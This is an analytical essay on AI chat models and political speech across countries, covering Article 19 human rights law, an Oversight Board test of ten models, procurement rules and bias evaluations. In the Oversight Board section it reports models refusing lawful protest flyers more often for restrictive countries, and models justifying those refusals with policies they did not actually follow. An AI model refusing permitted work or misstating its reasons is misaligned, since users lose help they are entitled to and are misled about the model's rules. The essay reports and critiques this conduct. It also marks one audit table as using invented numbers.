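The central text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states. It gives people an absolute right to hold opinions. It also gives them a right to seek, receive and share information across borders, which states may restrict under certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an official interpretation by the experts who monitor the treaty, sets out the test:

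1. A law must provide for the restriction, precisely enough for people to know what it forbids, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion.
2. The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other aim counts.
3. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to use the least intrusive measure that would work, and show a "direct and immediate connection" between the statement and the threat.

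China's ban on content that damages the country's image would probably fail the second step, since a state's image isn't on the list. India's map offence has a plausible aim in national security, but prosecutors don't have to prove a threat, which makes the third step hard to pass. The Committee also objects to laws against insulting heads of state, and to blasphemy laws unless they target incitement to hatred.

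The Covenant binds governments, not companies. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, extend the idea to businesses. Under *Guiding Principle 23*, as reproduced by Global NAPs, a company should obey local law and respect human rights wherever it operates. If the two conflict, it should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights. According to the official commentary, a company can't always do this fully, but it should go as far as it can and be able to show its efforts.

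This helps a developer judge a government's demand, but not write the answer. In the invented country, the Covenant counts against the law that forbids account B. If the government repealed that law, the developer would still have to decide whether to give B 30%, 50% or 90% of the reply.

### The Oversight Board's ten models

The Oversight Board, which uses Article 19 in its cases about Meta's platforms, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in July 2026. To test whether models carry one country's speech restrictions into another, researchers put seven questions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two questions asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The last two asked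 for a justification of violence against the authorities and for a violent satirical poem.

The questions covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each place had four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and the researchers repeated every request five times. They sent the requests in English from Australia in March 2026 and received 13,524 usable replies.

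The models refused 14% of the flyer and poem requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The other questions showed no significant gap. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups and refused more than 90% of requests involving violence.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
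| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Three of these eight models treated the two groups almost identically. For the averages to be 14% and 34%, the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must together have refused roughly 45% and 65% of requests. Google's two models also behaved quite differently from each other, so a company's nationality or general policy can't explain the pattern.

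Most of the models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between requests to organise people and requests to express an opinion.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and less likely to find good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Replies that advised against protesting in restrictive places were often warnings rather than praise for the government. Of these 232 replies, 57% mentioned risk in the model's reasoning, compared with 12% of such replies about permissive places.

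#### Rules that don't seem to exist

Models often explained their refusals by citing policies they didn't follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 usually declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, once adding that this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". It wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, saying it doesn't criticise specific world leaders, but wrote all five against Erdogan. It cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when asked for flyers against the Thai king, although that law doesn't apply in Australia.

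The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused. The user may still believe the explanation and wrongly conclude that the developer has an even-handed rule.

#### What the test can't settle

The Board says it can't determine whether the gap comes from the training text, the later training on preferred answers, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. It draws no firm conclusions about any particular model, and newer models have replaced most of those it tested. The researchers used programming interfaces with the hosting companies' extra filters switched off, so the results may not match what people see in an app. They didn't test whether a user's language or location changes the answer.

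Speech laws alone don't easily explain Taiwan's refusal rate. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet its rate was the fifth-highest of the ten places, above one of the restrictive ones. Models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject regardless of its laws.

Caution could also explain part of the gap. Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison, so refusing a flyer might protect someone in Bangkok. A model reached through a programming interface normally gets no information about the user's location, and may treat a request for a flyer about Thailand as coming from there. But this only partly excuses the result, because the person in Brisbane still doesn't get a lawful flyer. The model could instead write the flyer and mention the legal risk in Thailand.

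Paolo Carozza, the Oversight Board's co-chair, calls this "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders" in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. "Proxy" suggests that somebody is acting for the governments, which the test can't show, though the effect on the user may be the same.

#### What the Board wants developers to do

The Board asks developers to disclose government requests that affect a model's output, from training onwards, and to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. When a law, company policy or government pressure influences a reply, users should get a notice identifying the restriction and the country. Developers should also look for speech restrictions that a model has picked up unintentionally, and report what they find to the businesses that build on the model.

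OpenAI's promise to tell ChatGPT users about legally required omissions covers some of this, but the Board would also include omissions made under informal pressure. A developer knows when it has added a filter or an instruction and can attach a notice, but it can't easily do so when the model learned in training to avoid a topic. Having the model write its own notice would risk more of the explanations described above.

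### Faurisson and the gas chambers

A standard used only to criticise Beijing or Bangkok would look partial, so it is worth applying it to Europe too. General comment No. 34 states that laws penalising "opinions about historical facts" are incompatible with the Covenant, and it rules out general bans on mistaken opinions and incorrect interpretations of the past. De Baets (2017), in *The United Nations Human Rights Committee’s view of the past*, summarises the Committee's position as a right, but not a duty, to remember. On its face, the comment condemns several European denial laws, including France's Gayssot Act.

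Yet the same Committee had upheld a conviction under that Act. Robert Faurisson, a former literature professor, told a French magazine in 1990 that he had excellent reasons not to believe in the extermination of the Jews or in "the magic gas chamber", which he called a dishonest fabrication. A Paris court convicted him and the magazine's editor, and an appeal court ordered them to pay about 374,000 francs, including compensation to associations of resistance fighters and deportees. Faurisson complained that the law obstructed historical research.

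In *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation in Faurisson's conviction. It reasoned that his statements, read in context, could raise or strengthen antisemitic feelings, and that the conviction protected the Jewish community's right to live without fear of antisemitism. France's justice minister had called Holocaust denial the principal vehicle of antisemitism, and the Committee saw no argument before it that undermined the case for the restriction.

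Several members agreed with the result but criticized the law. Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer, joined by Eckart Klein, thought it was so broad that it seemed to forbid honest research, and that a less drastic law could have achieved the same aim. They accepted the conviction because Faurisson had singled out Jewish historians and implied that the victims invented their own murder. Rajsoomer Lallah objected that parliament had assumed all denial to be antisemitic instead of leaving judges to decide, but he thought the French courts had corrected this by examining what Faurisson actually said.

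The two positions are therefore compatible up to a point. Together, they allow a state to punish a Holocaust denier for attacking Jews but not for being wrong about history. In 1996 the Committee was judging only one conviction, and it warned that the Act could violate the Covenant in other circumstances. *General comment No. 34* cites the Faurisson case in the footnote to its rejection of memory laws.

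The Gayssot Act doesn't make that distinction. Someone who denied the gas chambers in dry prose, without accusing anybody of lying, could break the Act, and convicting them might well violate the Covenant. The evidence of necessity in Faurisson's case was also weak by the Committee's later standard, because a minister's general statement about antisemitism falls short of showing a direct and immediate connection between one interview and a specific threat.

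According to Legal Dialogue, the European Court of Human Rights can deny all protection to statements that cast doubt on clearly established historical facts, as it did in Roger Garaudy's case. The UN Committee instead examines the purpose and necessity of each restriction. A developer that promises to follow "human rights law" would still have to choose between these approaches if a user in Paris asked for an essay in the voice of a Holocaust denier.

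A developer can refuse that request under either approach. Consistency matters more in how it treats different governments. If it cites Article 19 when it resists Thailand's law on the monarchy, but follows France's law on history without comment, Thai officials can fairly accuse it of applying European preferences. The developer should at least give users in both countries the same kind of notice.

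### Is it just the developer's home standard?

Critics argue that a global standard is usually the local standard of a powerful country. The Oversight Board's test gives this argument some support, because all five places it classed as restrictive had to be rated "not free" by Freedom House, a Washington organisation that for decades got most of its money from the US government. China and Saudi Arabia could reasonably object to the use of those ratings, though the Board also required evidence of actual laws and prosecutions.

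The Covenant is harder to dismiss as American, since the United States ratified it only in 1992 and rejected any duty to ban incitement to hatred where a ban would limit free speech. But the world's largest countries haven't agreed to one version of it. Besides the American reservation, India joined in 1979 with a declaration that it would apply the rules on restrictions in line with its own constitution, and China signed in 1998 but has never ratified.

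Developers' rules are more exposed to the objection because the companies' home government is also a customer. In July 2025, the US government adopted its own definition of a neutral model in the White House's *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate its replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

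The order targets a real problem. One company's image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which was inaccurate. A Washington Post analysis found that GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of about 29 sensitive issues, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

But the order also lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. How far racism has shaped American institutions is a contested national narrative, and a definition of neutrality that labels one side's ideas as dogma favors the other side. An Indian minister who objected to a foreign model's account of caste could cite the order as a precedent.

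Its requirements are milder than its title suggests. Developers must not *intentionally* build partisan judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is close to Patten's neutrality of aim, so a slant the model absorbs from web pages would not break the rule. Companies can also comply by disclosing their judgments, which is much the same as the "output transparency" Fisher and colleagues describe.

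#### From the order to contracts

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, turned the order into instructions for agencies. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased replies. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

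Agencies may also ask for standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. They may ask what a developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. This covers China and the European Union and, read literally, California. A list of those changes would be very useful to a historian in Delhi, but it goes to the agency, with no requirement to publish it.

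The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires information (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and applying only weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

The rules spread during 2026. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) made the principles part of its purchasing policy. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. After objections, the agency published a narrower-sounding version in June about safeguarding data in language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing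 AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had serious complaints about the revised clause, including its unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). An association representing Microsoft and OpenAI argued that nobody can guarantee perfect accuracy because models give probable answers, and asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. GSA issued the clause around the end of September, to a mixture of relief and worry (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). In October the Pentagon gave its own buyers guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

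The order covers only what the government buys. Under it, Washington should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and a company could build a separate version for federal agencies. But training one model for everybody is cheaper, and President Trump plainly hoped for a wider effect. At the signing he said that other countries don't want "woke" AI either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Nobody has shown that the order has changed what users in Delhi or Nairobi read.

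#### A standard that people can argue with

Defenders of global standards can concede much of this and still prefer a published rule to a private one. Because the order is public, anyone can see that it names DEI and no other ideology. GSA published its drafts and revised them after receiving complaints. Evatt and Kretzmer put their criticism of the Gayssot Act on record, and lawyers can still cite it when challenging later convictions. As far as the Board could tell, Claude Sonnet 4's supposed rule about world leaders did not exist, so nobody could examine or challenge it in the same way.

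A public standard lets outsiders identify a bias, which is a good argument for publishing the standard but a weaker argument that it is fair. Outsiders also need someone who has to answer them. Microsoft has lawyers who can comment on a draft clause, but a Thai student who wants an AI model to write a flyer has nobody to write to. The student can't take the developer to the UN Human Rights Committee either, because it only hears complaints against states.

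### Complying or leaving

When a government demands something that Article 19 wouldn't allow, a company has more options than obeying or leaving. BIICL, a London institute for international law, lists complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving. The Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped to found in 2008, commits its members to similar measures. Members should ask governments for written demands that cite a legal basis, interpret those demands narrowly, challenge unlawful ones where they can, and tell users when they block something.

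In January 2006, Google launched a censored search engine in China, google.cn, which told users when results had been removed because of local law. Google kept its email and blogging services off Chinese servers so that the police couldn't demand users' data there. It argued that a censored search engine would serve people better than none. Critics replied that Google was lending its name to censorship.

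In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack from China whose targets included the email accounts of human rights activists. Google said it would no longer censor its search results, and in March it began redirecting users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Chinese authorities filtered that site and later blocked most of Google's services. Google had handled roughly a third of China's searches, and most of its users there moved to Baidu, which continued to censor results. In 2018 reporters revealed that Google was developing another censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Many employees protested, and Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project.

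Neither choice worked well for Chinese users. Staying for four years didn't loosen the censorship, and neither did leaving. Leaving ended Google's part in it and spared the company further concessions as the rules tightened, but residents lost a better source on medicine and science as well as on politics.

The 2006 compromise would be harder to repeat with a chat model. A search company can remove ten links, tell users it has done so and still present the other results honestly. China limits refusals by chat models, so a developer can't simply omit the contested parts of history and explain why. A company that takes Guiding Principle 23 seriously would find very little of it that it could still honour, so staying out of mainland China is the more defensible choice for a model that answers questions about history.

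India and the EU leave developers more options. A developer can challenge a notice in an Indian court, as X has done, and in either place it can refuse or omit an answer and tell users why. Leaving India over the map offence would deprive hundreds of millions of people of a model because of one kind of picture. The developer could instead withhold those maps and have the model describe the borders in words.

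## Can the facts stay fixed while law and tone vary?

A developer that withholds a map but describes the border in words is making a compromise that could apply to many national disputes. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT, for example, keeps the facts the same in every country but lets the language and tone vary. It also allows omissions that the law requires, as long as the reply discloses them. The compromise works fairly well for India's northern border, at least in prose, but less well where a law requires secrecy or people disagree about the facts.

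### One border answer in four parts

Suppose someone in Delhi asks a chat model, "Where is India's northern border?" The model could reply in four parts:

1. *What the governments agree on.* India borders Pakistan, China, Nepal and Bhutan. India and Bhutan agree on their border, and India and Nepal agree on most of theirs. India and China have never settled their whole border and are still negotiating.
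2. *Who claims what.* India claims all of the former princely state of Jammu and Kashmir, and Pakistan claims most of it. China claims Aksai Chin in the west and, in the east, Arunachal Pradesh, which it calls Zangnan. Nepal claims a small area around Kalapani. If India held everything it claims, it would also border Afghanistan.
3. *Who controls what.* India governs Arunachal Pradesh, Kalapani, Jammu, the Kashmir Valley and most of Ladakh. Pakistan governs the areas to their north and west, including Gilgit-Baltistan. China governs Aksai Chin and the Shaksgam Valley. Indian and Chinese commanders disagree about where parts of the line between their forces run.
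4. *What local law has changed.* Indian law requires maps of India to match the Survey of India's. This reply therefore leaves out a map of who controls each area. The law has not changed the text.

The first three parts would be the same in Shanghai and Berlin, apart from translation. In Berlin, the model would say in the fourth part that no local law had changed the reply, and it could add a map that marks the claims with dotted lines. In Shanghai, the model would use the fourth part to explain that Chinese law allows only maps with China's official border.

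Sorting statements into fact, law and tone takes some care. India's home ministry counts Afghanistan as a neighbour, with a shared border of 106 km, because India claims the Pakistani-held land between them. A model that listed India's neighbours from an official Indian source would be taking India's side in that dispute.

| Part of the answer | India | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the governments agree on | Yes | Probably | Yes |
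| Who claims what | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Who controls what | Probably, in words | Possibly, in words | Yes |
| What local law has changed | Usually | Uncertain | Yes |

These are estimates, since no court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a reply. Both governments have said much the same as the third part, which looks the most dangerous. In 2020 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that China was illegally occupying about 38,000 square kilometres of Ladakh. China's foreign ministry describes Arunachal Pradesh as land under illegal Indian occupation. Each government therefore accepts that the other controls territory it claims, while calling that control illegal.

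That word also complicates the promise to vary only tone. India usually calls the Pakistani side of Kashmir "Pakistan-occupied", while Pakistan calls part of it "Azad", meaning free. If a developer treated these names as local style, its model could describe the same valley as occupied in Delhi and free in Lahore without changing the facts about who governs it. Most readers would call that a change of substance. The developer would do better to keep the verbs constant along with the facts, use "governs" everywhere, and report the official names as names.

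### A compulsory map, a secret order and a death toll

The border answer avoids the map problem by leaving out the map, but that is little help to a student who has to label one for homework. The developer could show the Survey's map in India with a note that it follows Indian law and doesn't show who controls each area. That would fit OpenAI's promise to identify anything it adds. But a student who copies the map into an essay will probably leave out the note, and without it the map shows Aksai Chin as ordinary Indian territory. Printing the note inside the image would help, but it might count as altering the official map, so withholding the map is safer both legally and factually.

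Telling users that a claim was left out can itself be a legal risk. India's 2009 rules on blocking orders under section 69A require "strict confidentiality" about requests and the action taken on them. Nobody has settled whether such an order can apply to a chat model's replies. If it can, a developer might break the rules by writing "the government ordered us to leave out this claim", but would break its promise to users if it wrote nothing.

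In China, the difficulty is how much the notice reveals. Google's censored search engine displayed notices there for four years, so a vague one isn't necessarily unlawful. "Some information is missing" would be the safer wording, but it would be nearly useless to readers, and OpenAI promises to specify the type of information removed. A notice that the model had left out "casualty figures for June 1989" would tell a curious reader what to search for, and an official could reasonably see it as defeating the purpose of the ban.

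A developer can partly remedy this by showing every user in a country a standing notice that official orders may affect answers there, and by publishing yearly totals of those orders. But people soon stop reading the notice, and neither remedy tells someone asking about 1989 that their answer is incomplete. If the law forbids even these remedies, the developer can't keep the promise and should either withdraw it for that country or decline to answer questions on the subject.

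The third difficulty arises even without censorship, when official sources disagree about a fact. A user might ask how many people died of Covid in India by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization's estimate is almost ten times the government's count, and the government rejects the method behind it. A model can attribute both figures and give the same reply everywhere. But the user would reasonably want to know which figure is closer to the truth, and attribution alone makes the two look equally reliable.

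The Indian government's own civil register shows about 2.1 million more deaths in 2021 than in 2020. Better registration may explain part of the rise, but such a large increase is still hard to reconcile with an official Covid count of under half a million. A developer could therefore have the model state plainly that the official count is too low, attribute the estimates of the true total, and mention the government's objection. In national disputes, evidence against one side is especially useful when it comes from that side's own records, which it can't easily call foreign propaganda.

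Somebody at the developer still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as fact. Under this compromise, one company sets the standard for facts in every country, even if everything else is local, and a mistake in that standard affects them all. If the developer published its sources for the most disputed answers, a historian in Pune could at least challenge those answers.

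### Would readers on both sides accept it?

Researchers have not tested an answer like the one about the border on Indian and Chinese readers. The closest large study is about American party politics. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The participants' 180,126 judgments appear in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

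The researchers also tested a simple instruction to be neutral. With it, the models gave more ambivalent answers and people saw less slant, Republicans especially. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. So wording can change how fair an answer seems, at least in the United States and with models from early 2025.

The questions were mostly about trade-offs between values, where more ambivalence may well improve the answer. On a factual question, it can make the answer worse. If a model became ambivalent about whether China controls Aksai Chin, its answer might please more readers, but fewer would learn who controls the territory.

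An older experiment suggests that perceptions are even less reliable in disputes between nations. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same television reports on a massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Readers in Delhi and Beijing could likewise each think the border answer was biased against their side, and complaints from both wouldn't prove that it was balanced. The American study of models is more informative because people in both parties saw the slant in the same direction, including many whose own party it favoured.

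#### Statements that opponents both accept

Community Notes, a feature of X, relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The software predicts each rating by adding four numbers: an overall average, the rater's usual generosity, the note's general helpfulness, and how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, based on past ratings. If only people with one viewpoint like a note, the viewpoint match accounts for most of its high ratings, and its helpfulness score stays low. X normally shows a note once that score reaches about 0.40.

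In a 2022 paper, researchers at the company, led by Stefan Wojcik, reported that people who saw notes chosen this way during the feature's American pilot were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. X has since opened the feature to many other countries, including India, but reduced resharing in one country doesn't show that it can select fair wording for a disputed border.

A developer could borrow the method by having people on opposing sides rate candidate sentences and keeping those that both sides accept. The result would depend heavily on the choice of raters. India's main parties both hold that Aksai Chin is Indian, so a panel balanced between their supporters would probably approve "Aksai Chin belongs to India", while a panel balanced between Indians and Chinese would probably reject it. "China governs Aksai Chin, and India claims it" has a better chance with both panels,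 because the two governments acknowledge both facts.

The method fails when people on opposite sides agree on something false, or reject something true because it embarrasses them both. Most proposed notes on X never appear. That is tolerable because a post can go without a note, but a chat model has to say something when a user asks. The ratings are therefore better suited to choosing between two accurate wordings than to deciding what happened.

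### What the developers' own tests measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political bias and publish the results. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses paired prompts. One prompt might ask for a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for a case for the Republicans'. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other, the pair scores badly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses five versions of a question, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. The answers should stay objective across all five.

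| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| Source of topics | Mainly current US politics | Mostly US party platforms, plus cultural issues |
| What the grader looks for | Unequal help, missing counterarguments, refusals | Dismissing the user, amplifying the user's slant, the model's own opinions, one-sided coverage, refusals |
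| Grader | A Claude model | GPT-5 thinking |
| Best score | 100% | 0 |

Anthropic's first published comparison of even-handedness, in November 2025, scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic treated the top four as roughly equal. A newer Claude model, Mythos 5.1, scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. The gain came from requests for persuasion and for funny stories with a political message. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

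In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. It ran 36 pairs of its own on two Claude models, and judges from other developers rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That agrees with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 100%.

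OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and it reported that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. These figures are from October 2025 and cover models that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias, but that estimate includes replies on all subjects, such as recipes and computer code.

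Using a model as the grader is practical and not obviously unfair. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But the graders could agree for bad reasons, and they didn't always apply the same standard. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A reply that politely evaded a question about Tiananmen Square could pass in the same way.

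#### Why a party test misses a border

Both tests place opinions on a line from American liberals to American conservatives, and most national disputes don't fall on that line. The Democratic Party, for example, has no position on Aksai Chin. Even a version built on Indian parties would miss that dispute, because those parties agree about it.

A model can also treat both sides equally and get the facts wrong. It could write two essays of similar length and quality, one defending India's border claims and one defending China's, and cite invented treaties in both. Anthropic's grader compares depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so it might give the pair a good score. Sometimes the two sides should be treated unequally. It would be a serious fault for a model to write equally good essays for and against the existence of the gas chambers, and a test should not reward it.

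Averages also hide failures on small subjects. If each pair were scored pass or fail, a model could score 99% on 1,350 pairs while failing the only pair on each of 13 national disputes.

The tasks also differ from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that, in a one-week sample, people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. They more often wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Anthropic's pairs include many requests for essays, stories and jokes, which expose favouritism well but reveal less about whether a plain question gets the same facts everywhere.

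*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions Anthropic's 94% score alongside the Oversight Board's flyer test. In the flyer test, an earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4, refused all five requests against Xi Jinping and all five against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but none against Donald Trump. The contrast shows how little one kind of test can predict the other, since a test that compared Trump with a Democrat would not have found this difference.

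Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't assess international politics and that other measures might give quite different results. OpenAI reports early signs that its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions, which it takes to suggest that its framework works globally. These kinds may well be universal, since coverage can be one-sided anywhere, but a grader can only recognise one-sided coverage of Kalapani if it knows Nepal's position. Questions drawn from American party platforms don't test that knowledge. Poli-Bias, which swaps the countries in a scenario, comes closer to measuring bias in national disputes, although it uses only English.

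### An audit of 3,600 answers

A newspaper, university or ministry could test the promise of fixed facts without the developer's help. A manageable test would put 30 questions to one model in four languages and from three locations, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 3,600 answers. For disputes involving India, the languages might be English, Hindi, Chinese and German, and the locations Delhi, Berlin and Singapore. Shanghai could replace Singapore if the model is available in mainland China.

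1. Write the questions before looking at any answers. About 20 should concern disputes, and ten should be controls, such as the border between France and Spain.
2. For each question, list about eight factual claims that a full answer might contain. People from both sides of the dispute should review the list, because anything missing from it becomes invisible to the audit.
3. Have native speakers translate the questions and check one another's work.
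4. Ask each question in a new conversation with memory switched off, within the same few days, and record the model's version. People in each city should do the asking, since a VPN may not fool the service.
5. Mark whether each answer states, denies or omits each claim, and whether it carries a legal notice. Two AI models from different developers can do the first pass, with the location hidden from them. Bilingual readers should check a few hundred answers by hand.

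The ten repeats matter because a single pair of replies can mislead. In repeat tests by The Stochastic Parrot, GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email to a neighbour for the Republican side in 7 of 10 attempts and for the Democratic side in 1 of 10. Someone who tried each version once would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no difference.

The table shows a possible result, using **invented numbers**. Each cell shows how many of the ten answers to "Where is India's northern border?" stated that China controls Aksai Chin.

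| Location | English | Hindi | Chinese | German | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 9 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 30 of 40 |
| Berlin | 9 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 33 of 40 |
| Singapore | 10 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 32 of 40 |
| Total | 28 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 95 of 120 |

The claim appears in 93% of the English answers and 43% of the Hindi ones. This 50-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rates for Delhi and Berlin differ by only 7.5 points, with a margin of about 18, so the audit found no clear effect of location.

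Indian law can't explain a gap that is just as large in Berlin and Singapore. If none of the 17 Hindi answers that lack the claim carries a notice, those answers break the fixed-facts rule, most likely because of the model's training text. If the claim had disappeared only in Delhi, in every language and with a notice each time, the developer would have kept to the compromise, and critics could focus on the law instead.

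An auditor should not rush to publish the most striking difference between languages. Thirty questions with eight claims each give 240 claims to compare. Even if the model treated every language alike, the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 12 of them by chance in any one comparison. The auditor should ask the questions again and report only the differences that reappear.
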